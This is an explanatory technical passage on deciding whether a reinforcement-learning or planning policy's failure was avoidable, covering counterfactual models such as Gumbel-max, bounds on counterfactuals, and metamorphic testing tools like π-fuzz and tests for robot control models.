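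A seed-specific fault may not be a fault in the general sense, which compares probabilities over all seeds. Suppose a car must choose between two lanes, and an oncoming driver then swerves into either lane with equal probability. Every policy crashes half the time, so none is at fault in the general sense. But after any crash, the other lane would have been safe under the same seed, so every crash is a seed-specific fault. The alternative policy succeeds only because the tester picks it after seeing which way the other driver swerved.

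Hindsight of this kind can even make the worse action look better. Suppose action A leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and action B with probability 0.3, and the two outcomes are independent. A is the better choice, but with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, A crashes where B would not, and B then looks better in hindsight.

In 1,000 runs with different seeds, A would crash about 100 times, and B would have been safe in about 70 of those runs. An investigator who looked only at A's crashes would find that B avoids 70% of them and might recommend B, even though it crashes three times as often as A. To see the mistake, she would also have to look at the 900 or so runs in which A was safe, because B would have crashed in about 270 of them.

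In the games that Eniser and colleagues tested, most seed-specific faults were also general faults. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on its legs, 98% were, when they estimated each failure probability from 50 runs. But their method reports a seed-specific fault only if the same policy has succeeded from a harder state under the same seed, so the figure may not hold for seed-specific faults that testers find in other ways. In an environment without chance events, the two definitions are equivalent.

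Testing under a single seed also misses faults. In Highway, a simple driving game that allows exact checks, Eniser and colleagues found about 589 faulty states on average but only about 80 seed-specific faults. The policy happened to succeed from many of the faulty states under the one seed they tried.

### What transition probabilities leave open

The figure of 0.07 depends on the outcomes of A and B being independent. The transition probabilities give the share of runs in which each action leads to a crash, but they don't determine how often both actions would lead to a crash in the same run.

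Suppose a simulator draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and A leads to a crash when u is below 0.1. If B leads to a crash when u is below 0.3, B crashes under every seed for which A does. If B instead leads to a crash when u is 0.7 or more, the two never crash under the same seed. If the simulator draws a separate number for B, the outcomes are independent. The table shows the probability of each combination of outcomes and, in the last column, the probability that B would have been safe given that A crashed.

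| How the crashes overlap | Only A crashes | Both crash | Only B crashes | Neither crashes | B safe, given that A crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's crashes lie inside B's | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Never coincide | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |

Any of these rows could describe a real street. If A is braking early and B is braking late on the same ice, conditions that cause a crash under A will probably cause one under B too. If A is taking the left lane and B the right, and an oncoming driver swerves left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.3, no swerve causes a crash under both.

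In all three versions of the simulator, action A crashes in 10% of runs and action B in 30%. Test runs on the street can't show which version is accurate, however many there are, because each run reveals the outcome of only one action. Repeated samples from a language model have the same limitation. Rerunning a crash in the simulator under the same seed gives a definite answer, but that answer depends partly on how someone happened to write the simulator.

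### The Gumbel-max model

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes a way to choose among such versions. Its starting example has four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. A program can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into sections with these lengths, draw a random number from the interval and return the outcome whose section contains it.

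Suppose the first action produced outcome 2. If the sections are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the second action would have produced outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the second action would have produced outcome 4. The first answer is odd because the second action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 equally likely, so there seems to be no reason for the result to change from 2 to 3.

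Oberst and Sontag introduce a condition called counterfactual stability to rule out such answers. If outcome i occurred, the outcome under another action can change to j only if that action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome a score and selects the outcome with the highest score. The score of outcome i is log pᵢ + gᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability under the chosen action and gᵢ is random noise. To generate each gᵢ, a program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(−log u). With this noise, outcome i occurs with probability pᵢ, so the model reproduces the transition probabilities.

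To find out what B would have done after A crashed, the investigator follows these steps:

1. She draws noise for "crash" and for "safe" many times and keeps only the draws under which A crashes. One such draw is 3.0 for "crash" and 0.4 for "safe". Under A, the scores are log 0.1 + 3.0 = 0.70 and log 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.29, so "crash" wins.
2. She keeps the noise and replaces A's probabilities with B's. The scores become log 0.3 + 3.0 = 1.80 and log 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.04, so "crash" wins again.
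3. She repeats this for all the draws she kept and counts how often "safe" wins.

Here "safe" never has the highest score, because B raises the score of "crash" and lowers that of "safe". Under this model, B would therefore certainly have crashed too, as in the first row of the table. If the recorded outcome is rare, the first step discards most of its draws. Oberst and Sontag describe a faster method that draws the highest score first and then draws the other scores below it. For a longer run, the investigator repeats the procedure at each time step. The alternative run stays identical to the recorded one until the first changed action.

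The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the outcomes. Suppose the car was in the left lane and crashed because the oncoming driver, who swerves left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.3, swerved left. The car would have been safe in the right lane, so the probability that the right lane would have avoided the crash should be 1. If the only outcomes are "crash" and "safe", the Gumbel-max model wrongly implies that the right lane would have been no better. If each outcome also records the car's lane, no outcome is possible under both actions, so the recorded crash carries no information about the alternative and the model gives 0.7. The model gives the correct answer of 1 if it treats the driver's swerve as a separate variable with its own noise, because the swerve then stays the same whichever lane the car takes.

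Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone can't distinguish their model from others that fit the same transition probabilities. They designed it to help doctors examine a proposed treatment policy and tested it on simulated patients with sepsis. They estimated the transition probabilities from 1,000 recorded treatments but left out the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. A policy trained on the resulting model looked better than the one used to treat the patients, by both standard and counterfactual estimates, but it did worse on new simulated patients.

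In about 10% of the recorded cases, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet the model, which had no glucose variable, predicted a quick discharge. Oberst and Sontag exposed the error by comparing the prediction with the patient's full record. A claim that another policy would have prevented a death may therefore result only from a variable missing from the model.

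### Better runs with few changes

Proving that an accident was avoidable doesn't identify which decision should have been different. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, come closer to identifying it by searching for the best alternative sequence of actions that changes at most k recorded actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to calculate P̃(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s would have led to state s′ at a particular step, given what actually happened at that step.

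The search works backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected total reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still allowed. Then

h(s, r, c) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s, a, s′) × h(s′, r − 1, c′)],

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The number of changes left, c′, is c if a is the recorded action and c − 1 if it is not. Once no changes are left, only the recorded action is available. If the investigator sets the reward to −1 for a collision that ends the run and to 0 for everything else, the result is the negative of the lowest collision probability that k changes could have achieved. A result of −0.2, for example, means that the best choice of up to k changes would have lowered the probability of a collision to 0.2.

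The search produces a policy instead of a fixed list of actions because, after the first change, chance may lead to several states, and the best place for the next change can differ between them. Tsirtsis and colleagues apply the method to synthetic data and to real data from cognitive behavioural therapy, where a therapist might want to know which few decisions could have led to a better result for a patient. The method requires a small number of distinct states and actions, and its answers depend on the Gumbel-max assumption.

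### Bounds on the counterfactual

An investigator who doesn't want to rely on one model of chance can calculate the range of answers that all the possible models allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) do this for each transition in a run in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. A model of chance is a probability distribution over complete tables, each of which lists the next state for every combination of state and action. To find the highest and lowest counterfactual probability, a program could in principle search all the distributions that reproduce the transition probabilities, but with only ten states and four actions there are 10⁴⁰ possible tables. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds.

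Suppose the recorded transition had probability p, and another action leads to some outcome with probability q. Without further assumptions, the probability that the other action would have led to that outcome on this occasion is

at least max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and at most min(1, q / p).

If A crashed, its crash probability p is 0.1 and the probability q that B is safe is 0.7. The bounds on the share of A's crashes that B would have avoided are then 0 and 1, which rule nothing out. If B crashed, p is 0.3 and q, now the probability that A is safe, is 0.9. The lower bound is (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.3, or about 0.67, so A would have avoided at least two-thirds of B's crashes, however the chance events overlap.

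The same reasoning connects the general definition of a fault to a particular accident. If a policy fails with probability P from some state and the best policy fails with probability P∗ from the same state, then the best policy would have avoided a given failure with probability at least 1 − P∗/P. This bound is zero when the policy was already the best available.

Wide bounds on each transition compound over many steps until they are of little use. Lally and colleagues narrow them by assuming counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative case, and not observing an outcome that could have occurred can't make it more likely.

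The Gumbel-max model can violate the second part. In one example, the recorded transition led to state 1 but could have led to state 0 or 2. From a different starting state, the next state is 0 with probability 0.4 or 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of state 2 to 0.65, although state 2 was possible in the recorded case and did not occur. Without assumptions, the bounds on the probability of state 2 are 0 and 1, while the two conditions together fix it at 0.6.

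In most cases the two conditions narrow the bounds only slightly. Lally and colleagues measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds in GridWorld, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In a version where chance plays a small part, the gap was 0.08 with both conditions and 0.10 with neither. In a much more random version, it was 0.55 with both and 0.65 with neither, because it is harder to tell what another action would have done when the outcome depends more on chance.

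Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to find policies with the best worst-case result over all the models of chance. Averaged over 100 recorded runs, these policies had better worst-case results than policies based on the Gumbel-max model in all five test environments. Because they chose the policies for their worst-case results, the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. In Frozen Lake, another navigation task, the average worst-case reward was 37.3 for their policies and 2.6 for the Gumbel-max ones, so relying on a single model of chance can greatly reduce the reward if that model is wrong.

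These calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each probability with an interval estimated from data and calculate bounds that hold for every value in the intervals. In the less random version of GridWorld, they bounded the reward that an optimal policy would have collected in place of the recorded one. With 10,000 simulated runs, the lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million runs they were 241 and 389, and with exact transition probabilities 249 and 387. More data brings the estimated bounds closer to the exact ones, but can't close the gap between 249 and 387, which comes from not knowing how the chance events overlap.

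The 2026 method also finds the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a chosen expected reward under every model that fits the data. The Gumbel-max model often gives too low a number. An investigator who relied on it might report that one different decision would have been enough, even though other models that fit the data equally well imply that it would not.

The number of changes to allow also depends on which outcome the analyst wants to avoid. In one recorded GridWorld run, the agent walked into a fire. With one change allowed, the best policy turns back towards the start at the second step, and most of the alternative runs avoid the fire but none reaches the goal. With two changes allowed, the best policy replaces the action that led into the fire, and over 60% of the alternative runs reach the goal.

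## Comparing a harder case with an easier one

Suppose a driverless car gets through heavy traffic without a crash. An investigator removes one of the other cars, keeps everything else the same and runs the driving policy again, and this time the car crashes. The crash was avoidable, because the car could have driven as though the missing car were still there. The investigator can show this without searching for a better policy. The policy is also inconsistent, because it failed at an easier version of a task it had managed.

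Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how its outputs should relate to each other. For example, opening a new road can't make the shortest route between two towns longer, because the old route is still open. If a route planner returns a longer route after a tester adds a road to the map, the new answer must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the shortest route. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and Eniser and colleagues found one that works for policies.

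### What makes a case easier

The harder and easier cases are related by relaxation, a change to a state that makes its task no harder. Formally, state t relaxes state s if, for every policy πₛ, there is a policy πₜ that succeeds from t under every seed for which πₛ succeeds from s.

The definition is about what policies could achieve, so the policy under test may still do worse from t than from s. The definition also requires a single πₜ to match πₛ under all seeds. If the tester could choose a different πₜ for each seed, she would be choosing with hindsight.

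In the highway example, s is the road with the extra car and t is the road without it. For any policy πₛ on the road with the extra car, we can define πₜ as the policy that makes the same decisions on t that πₛ would make if the extra car were there. If the other cars also behave as they would with the extra car there, πₜ avoids a crash whenever πₛ does. Giving an agent more fuel or a later deadline is usually a relaxation too, since the agent can ignore the extra fuel or time.

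When every action has one fixed outcome, the definition becomes very permissive. State t then relaxes s unless s can be solved and t can't. This is still enough for the test, because if t relaxes s, a success from s proves that t can be solved too.

### Why the failure was avoidable

Suppose t relaxes s and the policy π fails more often from t than from s. Eniser and colleagues prove that t is then a fault of π, meaning that some other policy would fail less often from t. The proof is one chain of inequalities:

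P_φ(π, t) > P_φ(π, s) ≥ P∗_φ(s) ≥ P∗_φ(t).

1. P_φ(π, t) > P_φ(π, s) is the tester's finding that the policy does worse in the easier case.
2. P_φ(π, s) ≥ P∗_φ(s) holds because P∗_φ(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s.
3. P∗_φ(s) ≥ P∗_φ(t) follows from the definition of relaxation. Take a policy that achieves the lowest failure probability from s. Some policy succeeds from t under all the seeds for which this one succeeds from s, so it fails from t with probability at most P∗_φ(s). The best policy from t can't do worse than that.

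The two ends of the chain give P_φ(π, t) > P∗_φ(t), which is the definition of a fault.

Suppose the car crashes in 10% of runs on the fuller road and 15% on the emptier one. The best policy for the emptier road then crashes in at most 10% of runs. It would have avoided at least a third of the tested policy's crashes on that road, by the bound given earlier, 1 − P∗/P. The tester learns this without finding the best policy or calculating its failure probability.

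If π succeeds from s but fails from t under the same seed, its run from t is a seed-specific fault, because the definition guarantees that some policy succeeds from t under that seed.

In both versions, the comparison shows a fault in how the policy handled the easier case. It doesn't show whether the policy also did badly in the harder one.

### How π-fuzz finds pairs of cases

Eniser and colleagues built a tool called π-fuzz that searches for such pairs automatically. Its name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by giving it large numbers of random inputs. The tool needs the policy and a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but not a list of the transition probabilities. It builds a pool of test states as follows:

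1. It picks a starting point, which is a state already in the pool with probability 0.8 and a new random initial state otherwise.
2. It takes a random number of steps from there, up to 3 in a driving game and up to 25 in the other two games tested. With probability 0.2 it samples these actions from the probabilities that the policy's network assigns to them, and otherwise it picks them uniformly at random.
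3. It adds the resulting state to the pool if the state is far enough, in straight-line distance, from every state already there.

Starting from pool states takes the search further from the usual initial states. Sampling actions from the policy helps in games where random actions soon lead to states from which no policy could recover.

Once the pool is complete, the tester can apply any of three oracles to each state:

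- The general oracle estimates how often the policy fails from the test state and from harder versions of it. It reports the test state as a fault if the policy fails less often from a harder version.
- The basic seed oracle applies when the policy fails from the test state under a given seed. It reports a seed-specific fault if the policy succeeds from a harder version under the same seed.
- The extended seed oracle applies when the policy succeeds from the test state. It looks for easier versions from which the policy fails under the same seed, and reports those failures.

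Each oracle tries up to 500 harder or easier versions of a test state, each made with one small change, such as adding or removing one car. A fault shows up only when the policy succeeds in the harder case and fails in the easier one, which is more likely when the two are similar in difficulty. Large changes would rarely reveal a fault, because a policy that crashes in light traffic will probably also crash with ten more cars, and one that copes with heavy traffic will probably cope with an empty road.

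### Results in three games

*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports experiments in three games. The counts differ slightly from the figures given earlier for Highway and LunarLander, which come from a different set of runs. Each count is an average over eight test runs with a 24-hour limit.

| Game | Task | Easier version | Policy's average reward | Best possible reward | Seed-specific faults found by the basic oracle |
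|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Reach the end of a two-lane road without a crash | One car fewer ahead | 21 | About 30 | 73.5 |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower ground | 205 | Over 200 | 34.6 |
| BipedalWalker | Walk a two-legged robot across rough ground | Smoother ground | 302 | Slightly over 300 | 13.3 |

The policies had trained for 20,000 episodes in Highway and a million in each of the other games, so the faults come from policies that score well on average.

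In Highway, where exact checks are possible, a perfect seed oracle found 82.0 seed-specific faults on average, compared with 73.5 for the basic seed oracle. A perfect general oracle found 650.1 faults, compared with 631.6 for π-fuzz's general oracle. An oracle that counted every failure against the policy would have raised many false alarms. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the failures from pool states were unavoidable.

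The extended seed oracle reported about 16,000 additional faults in Highway. One test state can produce up to 500 easier versions, so many of these faults may come from the same weakness in the policy.

As in the earlier runs, almost all the seed-specific faults in LunarLander were also general faults. The share was 99% for those that the basic oracle found, with 30 runs for each estimate. This is strong evidence because each fault had to pass one further comparison with the harder state that had exposed it. If the policy were equally reliable from both states, at most half of the faults would pass by chance.

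The seed oracle is also much faster, taking 0.4 seconds per state in Highway compared with 10.1 for the general oracle. A tester can use it as a filter and estimate probabilities only for the states it flags, which took 0.6 seconds per state. But the filter misses the many faults that don't show up under the chosen seed.

#### Thirty runs and 500 comparisons

The general oracle's count is less reliable, because it estimates each failure probability from only 30 runs and then makes up to 500 comparisons. Suppose the tested policy fails with probability 0.1 from a test state and from each of 500 slightly harder versions of it, and no policy could do better. The test state then isn't a fault. But the policy will fail at least once in 30 runs from the test state with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96. If it does, some of the harder versions will almost certainly produce fewer failures by luck,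 and the oracle will report a fault that doesn't exist.

The proof that every reported state is a fault holds only if the probabilities are exact. The close totals in Highway are encouraging, but they don't show that the two oracles flagged the same states. Enişer considered 30 runs reasonable for these games based on limited experiments, and left confidence bounds to future work.

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It compares total rewards instead of failures, and flags the easier state only if the policy collects less reward there in all N paired runs. If the policy performed equally well from both states, ten independent pairs would all meet this condition by chance less than once in a thousand times.

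The rule can miss real faults. If crashes alone determined the reward, a policy that crashed in 10% of harder runs and 30% of easier ones would do worse on the easier side in only 27% of pairs, and almost never in ten pairs in a row.

#### Variety and the number of faults

Requiring pool states to be far apart reduces the number of faults found but makes them more varied. In LunarLander, the basic seed oracle found 34.6 faults with the requirement and 261.0 without it. The average distance between the faulty states was 1.6 with it and 1.0 without. An engineer who wants examples for retraining may prefer more faults, while a tester who wants to know how many kinds of situation the policy mishandles may prefer more variety.

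Steering a fuzzer towards unusual situations doesn't always help. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) repeated and extended the evaluation of another policy fuzzer, MDPFuzz, which favours test cases that cover new parts of the state space. A version without this guidance did better in most cases. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) instead steers the search towards signs of poor decisions, such as taking detours or almost returning to an earlier state. This improved fault-finding in many of the experiments.

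### Finding easier cases automatically

In the three games, a person decided which changes make a task easier. Eisenhut and colleagues automate this step for classical planning. Their method starts from simulation relations between states. State t simulates state s if every action available in s is also available in t, and taking it in t leads to a state that simulates the one it leads to from s. Any plan that works from s then also works from t.

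For example, a delivery truck with a full tank can do anything the same truck can do with half a tank. A program can discover this from the formal description of the task, without anyone telling it that fuel is useful.

Eisenhut and colleagues use a more general tool, a dominance function D(s, t), which also measures how much easier state t is than state s. Its value never exceeds h∗(s) − h∗(t), the difference between the costs of optimal plans from the two states. If D(s, t) is 2, t is easier than s by at least 2. If it is −3, t may be harder, but by at most 3. A value of −∞ provides no information about the pair. To keep the calculation manageable, the program divides the task's variables into groups, calculates a value for each group and adds the values.

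Suppose t is the same as s except that one parcel has already reached its destination. Loading and unloading the parcel each cost 1, so D(s, t) is 2. If the policy's cost is 12 from s and 11 from t, its cost falls by only 1 in the easier case. From t, the truck could have followed the plan from s without loading and unloading that parcel, at a cost of 10, so t is a fault.

The comparison can work even when t is the harder state. Suppose the truck in t needs 3 units of fuel to reach its position in s, and everything else is the same. If the policy uses 12 units from s and 16 from t, t is a fault, because the truck could have driven to its position in s and finished from there using 15 units in total.

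In general, if the policy reaches the goal from s and D(s, t) is finite, t is a fault whenever

c_π(s) − c_π(t) < D(s, t).

When the policy also reaches the goal from t, the proof takes one step. Since D(s, t) is at most h∗(s) − h∗(t), the condition implies

c_π(t) − h∗(t) > c_π(s) − h∗(s) ≥ 0.

The left side is the policy's excess cost from t. It is greater than the excess cost from s, which can't be negative, so the policy's plan from t isn't optimal. If the policy never reaches the goal from t, then t is a fault, because the dominance function guarantees that a plan exists.

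#### Sharing bounds between states

The simplest oracle built on this criterion is the state-morphing oracle. It changes one variable of the test state at a time, keeps the changed states that have a finite dominance value, and runs the policy from up to ten of them. These extra runs add a lot of computing time when the policy is a slow network.

The bound-maintenance oracle makes better use of runs that have already taken place. For every state s that it encounters, it stores u(s), the lowest cost at which it knows the goal can be reached. At first this is the cost of the policy's own run. For each pair of states, it then applies the rule

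u(t) ← min(u(t), u(s) − D(s, t)).

If u(t) falls below the policy's cost from t, then t is a fault. In the parcel example, u(s) is 12 and D(s, t) is 2, so u(t) falls to 10, which is below the policy's 11. If the program later finds a plan from s with a cost of 9, it can lower u(t) to 7 and report s as a fault too. One better plan can expose faults in many states the oracle has already examined.

The better plan can come from the policy or from a search program. If it comes from a search program, the oracle does not depend on the policy having succeeded in a related case.

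Eisenhut and colleagues tested these oracles on neural-network policies in nine planning domains. The table shows six of those domains. Each figure is the percentage of test states that an oracle flagged as faults, counting only states that all the compared oracles had time to process. The search-based oracle tries to improve the policy's plan or, if the policy failed, to find a plan. The combined oracle uses both bound maintenance and this search.

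| Domain | State morphing | Bound maintenance, no search | Bound maintenance, short search | Search-based oracle | Combined oracle | Flagged by any oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
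| MBlocks | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Comparing states was almost enough on its own in Satellite but missed most of the faults in Gripper and Storage. In Gripper, the short search found faults in 64.0% of the states by itself and in 84.0% when it shared its bounds with other states, so the two methods found different faults. Blocksworld was the only one of the nine domains where another oracle flagged more states than the combined oracle.

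Bound maintenance was also generally faster than search. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, a search-based oracle eventually found clearly more faults, but it took more than half an hour to catch up with bound maintenance. An engineer who wants to start fixing faults quickly may therefore prefer bound maintenance.

### When the easier case isn't easier

The proof depends on the claim that one case relaxes the other. In classical planning, a program derives this claim from a complete description of the task. In the games, a person has to judge whether the claim is true, and that judgement is easier to defend for some changes than for others.

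Enişer argues that, in all three games, the decisions that avoid a crash in the harder case also avoid one in the easier case. This is clearest in Highway, where the other cars never change lane or speed. In LunarLander, if the ground is lower, a spacecraft that would have touched down gently is still in the air and has to make further decisions. In BipedalWalker, smoothing the ground may remove a bump that the robot's foot would have landed on. Some policy can probably still succeed in these easier cases, but not necessarily by repeating the same actions.

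On a real road, removing a vehicle can make the task harder. If a slow truck was holding up the traffic behind it, removing the truck lets that traffic arrive sooner and faster. The investigator would then have to show that the agent could have coped with the faster traffic.

#### Random events that shift

Removing a car can change the chance events that the remaining cars encounter, even if their drivers don't react to the removal, because in π-fuzz the chance events under a given seed depend partly on the state.

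Suppose a simulator draws one number for each car in turn, and a car leaves the road if its number is below 0.3. Cars A, B and C receive 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, so B leaves. If the tester removes A, B receives 0.9 and C receives 0.2, so B stays and C leaves, and the tested car may run into B. The emptier road is not easier under this seed, so such a crash doesn't prove a seed-specific fault.

The general test can still be valid despite this problem, because its proof requires only P∗_φ(s) ≥ P∗_φ(t), which can hold even if the seeds don't match. If B and C each leave with the same probabilities as before, independently of A, the shifted draws don't change the probabilities over all seeds. A simulator can also avoid the problem by giving each car its own sequence of random numbers, so that removing A doesn't change the numbers for B and C.

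*MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) states similar assumptions for a tool that compares an agent's runs from related starting states. The agent must choose the same action whenever it is in the same state, without relying on memory of earlier states. Any randomness must come from the environment and stay fixed throughout the run. Without the first assumption, an agent that draws its own random numbers could succeed in the harder case and fail in the easier one by luck.

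#### Agents with partial sight

The proof also assumes that policies have access to the full state. Suppose a car can't sense how slippery the road is. On ice it steers sharply enough to get round an obstacle, but on a dry road the same steering takes it into the oncoming lane. The dry road is easier because a car that steered less would pass safely, so the test reports a fault.

However, the car could not tell that it was in the easier case. A policy that always steered less would have avoided this crash, but it would have hit the obstacle on ice. Unless the car gets a better sensor, a fair comparison of policies uses their results over all the roads its sensors can't distinguish, weighted by how common each kind is.

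Removing an obstacle can also remove information. In fog, a car may follow the tail lights of the vehicle ahead and brake when that vehicle brakes for a queue. If the tester deletes that vehicle, the car loses its warning of the queue. The new case would be no harder for a policy with a full view of the road, but it might be harder for every policy limited to the car's sensors.

A tester can exclude the fog example by requiring both policies in the definition of relaxation to use only what the agent can sense. That requirement doesn't exclude the steering example, because "always steer less" needs no extra information, even though the car would have had no reason to choose that policy.

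### Policies that fail in both cases

A car that never brakes for pedestrians may hit someone whether the view is clear or not. Both crashes would be avoidable, but comparing them reveals no fault because the car's behaviour is consistent. Similarly, if a policy fails with probability 0.5 in both cases and the best policy never fails, the first inequality in the proof doesn't hold and the test finds no fault.

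*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) makes the same point about metamorphic testing in general, that the absence of a violation doesn't show that a system is free of faults. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A very bad policy may produce fewer reported faults than a mediocre one, because it succeeds in fewer harder cases that easier ones can be compared with. The search program that Mehta and colleagues use doesn't have this weakness, because it looks for a solution without relying on the agent's successes.

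The same limitation matters when engineers use the faults for training. Eniser, Lin and colleagues started some training runs from faulty states so that the policy would practise situations it had handled badly. But the number of reported faults can also fall because a policy gets worse in the harder cases, so they compared policies with similar average rewards. The extra practice clearly reduced the number of faults in two of six environments, reduced it slightly in two others, and had mixed results in the remaining two.

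## Testing whether decisions in related cases agree

The test with harder and easier cases compares how often, or how badly, a policy fails. An investigator can also compare the policy's decisions, even when neither case ends in an accident. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 8 m/s starts to brake 20 metres from a pedestrian when the truck beside her is white, but only 12 metres from her when the truck is blue. With the braking figures used earlier, the car takes 10.4 metres to stop, so it stops in time in both cases. But the truck's colour shouldn't affect when the car brakes, and at 10 m/s the car would take 15 metres to stop, so braking 12 metres away would cause a crash.

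A single decision can't be consistent or inconsistent on its own. Consistency is a relation between the decisions that a policy makes in two or more cases, and the investigator has to state which relation she expects before she can test for it. There are three common kinds:

- The decision stays the same when only irrelevant features change. The car should brake at the same point whatever the colour of the truck.
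- The decision changes in an expected direction when a relevant feature changes. The car should brake earlier on ice than on a dry road.
- No detour gives a cheaper route to the goal. If a delivery robot takes 40 steps to reach the kitchen, sending it towards the hall first shouldn't get it to the kitchen in 30.

The detour test can show directly that a better run existed. The 30-step run also reaches the kitchen, so the 40-step route was not the shortest. But if the car brakes at different points for white and blue trucks, the comparison doesn't show which decision was wrong. Sometimes neither is wrong, as when a car passes an obstacle on the left in one case and on the right in the other, with plenty of room on both sides.

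### From a source case to a verdict

Metamorphic testing works for single decisions as well as for outcomes. A tester who wants to know how a car responds to ice that its sensors can detect might proceed as follows:

1. She picks a source case. The car approaches a pedestrian at 10 m/s on a dry road and starts to brake 20 metres away.
2. She applies a transformation, which here makes the road icy and leaves everything else unchanged, including the car's speed.
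3. She runs the policy on the resulting follow-up case, and the car starts to brake 17 metres away.
4. She checks the relation that she chose before the test, which is that the car must start to brake at least as far from the pedestrian on ice as on a dry road.
5. She reaches a verdict. Since 17 is less than 20, the car has violated the relation.

*Gimitest* gives the general form of such a relation. If P(x) is the program's behaviour on input x, then

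rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y)),

where rᵢ is a relation between two inputs and rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the two outputs. In the example, rᵢ holds if y is the same scene as x with ice added, and rₒ holds if braking starts at least as early in y as in x. The tool can change the environment at the start of a run or at any later step, so a tester could also make the road icy halfway through. One of its examples is a spacecraft landing under doubled gravity, where the policy should use more thrust.

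A tester can apply the same transformation repeatedly, using each follow-up case as the source for the next. Differences small enough to pass each comparison can add up. If a car's braking point shifts by 1 metre each time she makes the truck slightly darker, the car would pass every comparison with a tolerance of 1 metre, but after five changes its braking point would have moved by 5 metres. She should therefore also compare the last case with the first.

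The tool's metamorphic experiment used the easier-case method on Cart Pole, a game in which a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced. It found over 100 cases in which the policy succeeded when the pole started at one angle but failed when it started closer to vertical. *Gimitest* doesn't give the number of tests, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

### Robots that pass the goal check

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction in words into motor commands. Testers usually check only whether the robot has reached its goal. In one standard task, the robot passes if it lifts an object at least 2 centimetres and keeps it there for five consecutive frames, even if it knocks over a cup on the way.

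Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compare the paths of the robot's hand instead. Three of their relations require the path to stay almost the same when the tester replaces a verb with a synonym, adds an object away from the target or changes the brightness of the lighting. A fourth requires the path to differ from the original by at least a set distance when the instruction becomes "Don't pick the apple". The fifth requires the path to shift roughly in proportion to the move when the tester moves the apple.

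They measure the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to slow down or stop but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Two paths that stay close together therefore have a small Fréchet distance between them, even if the robot moved faster along one of them.

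The experiment covered five models, two simulated robots and four tasks. Valle and colleagues started from 1,864 source cases that had passed the goal check and made five follow-up cases from each. They applied both the goal check and the relations to all 9,320 follow-up cases. The table shows the results for three distance thresholds.

| Threshold | Failed only the goal check | Violated only the relation | Both | Share of follow-up cases that violated the relation |
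|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 25% |

The shares in the last column largely reflect the thresholds that Valle and colleagues chose, which were at about the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile of the distances in a preliminary analysis. A threshold at the median puts about half of the pairs on each side, however well the robots perform. The 1,991 cases that only the relations flagged at 0.2 metres are therefore candidates for inspection, and Valle and colleagues describe violations as potential faults.

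The violations are somewhat associated with failure. At 0.2 metres, the robot failed the goal check in 56% of the cases that violated a relation and in 37% of the others.

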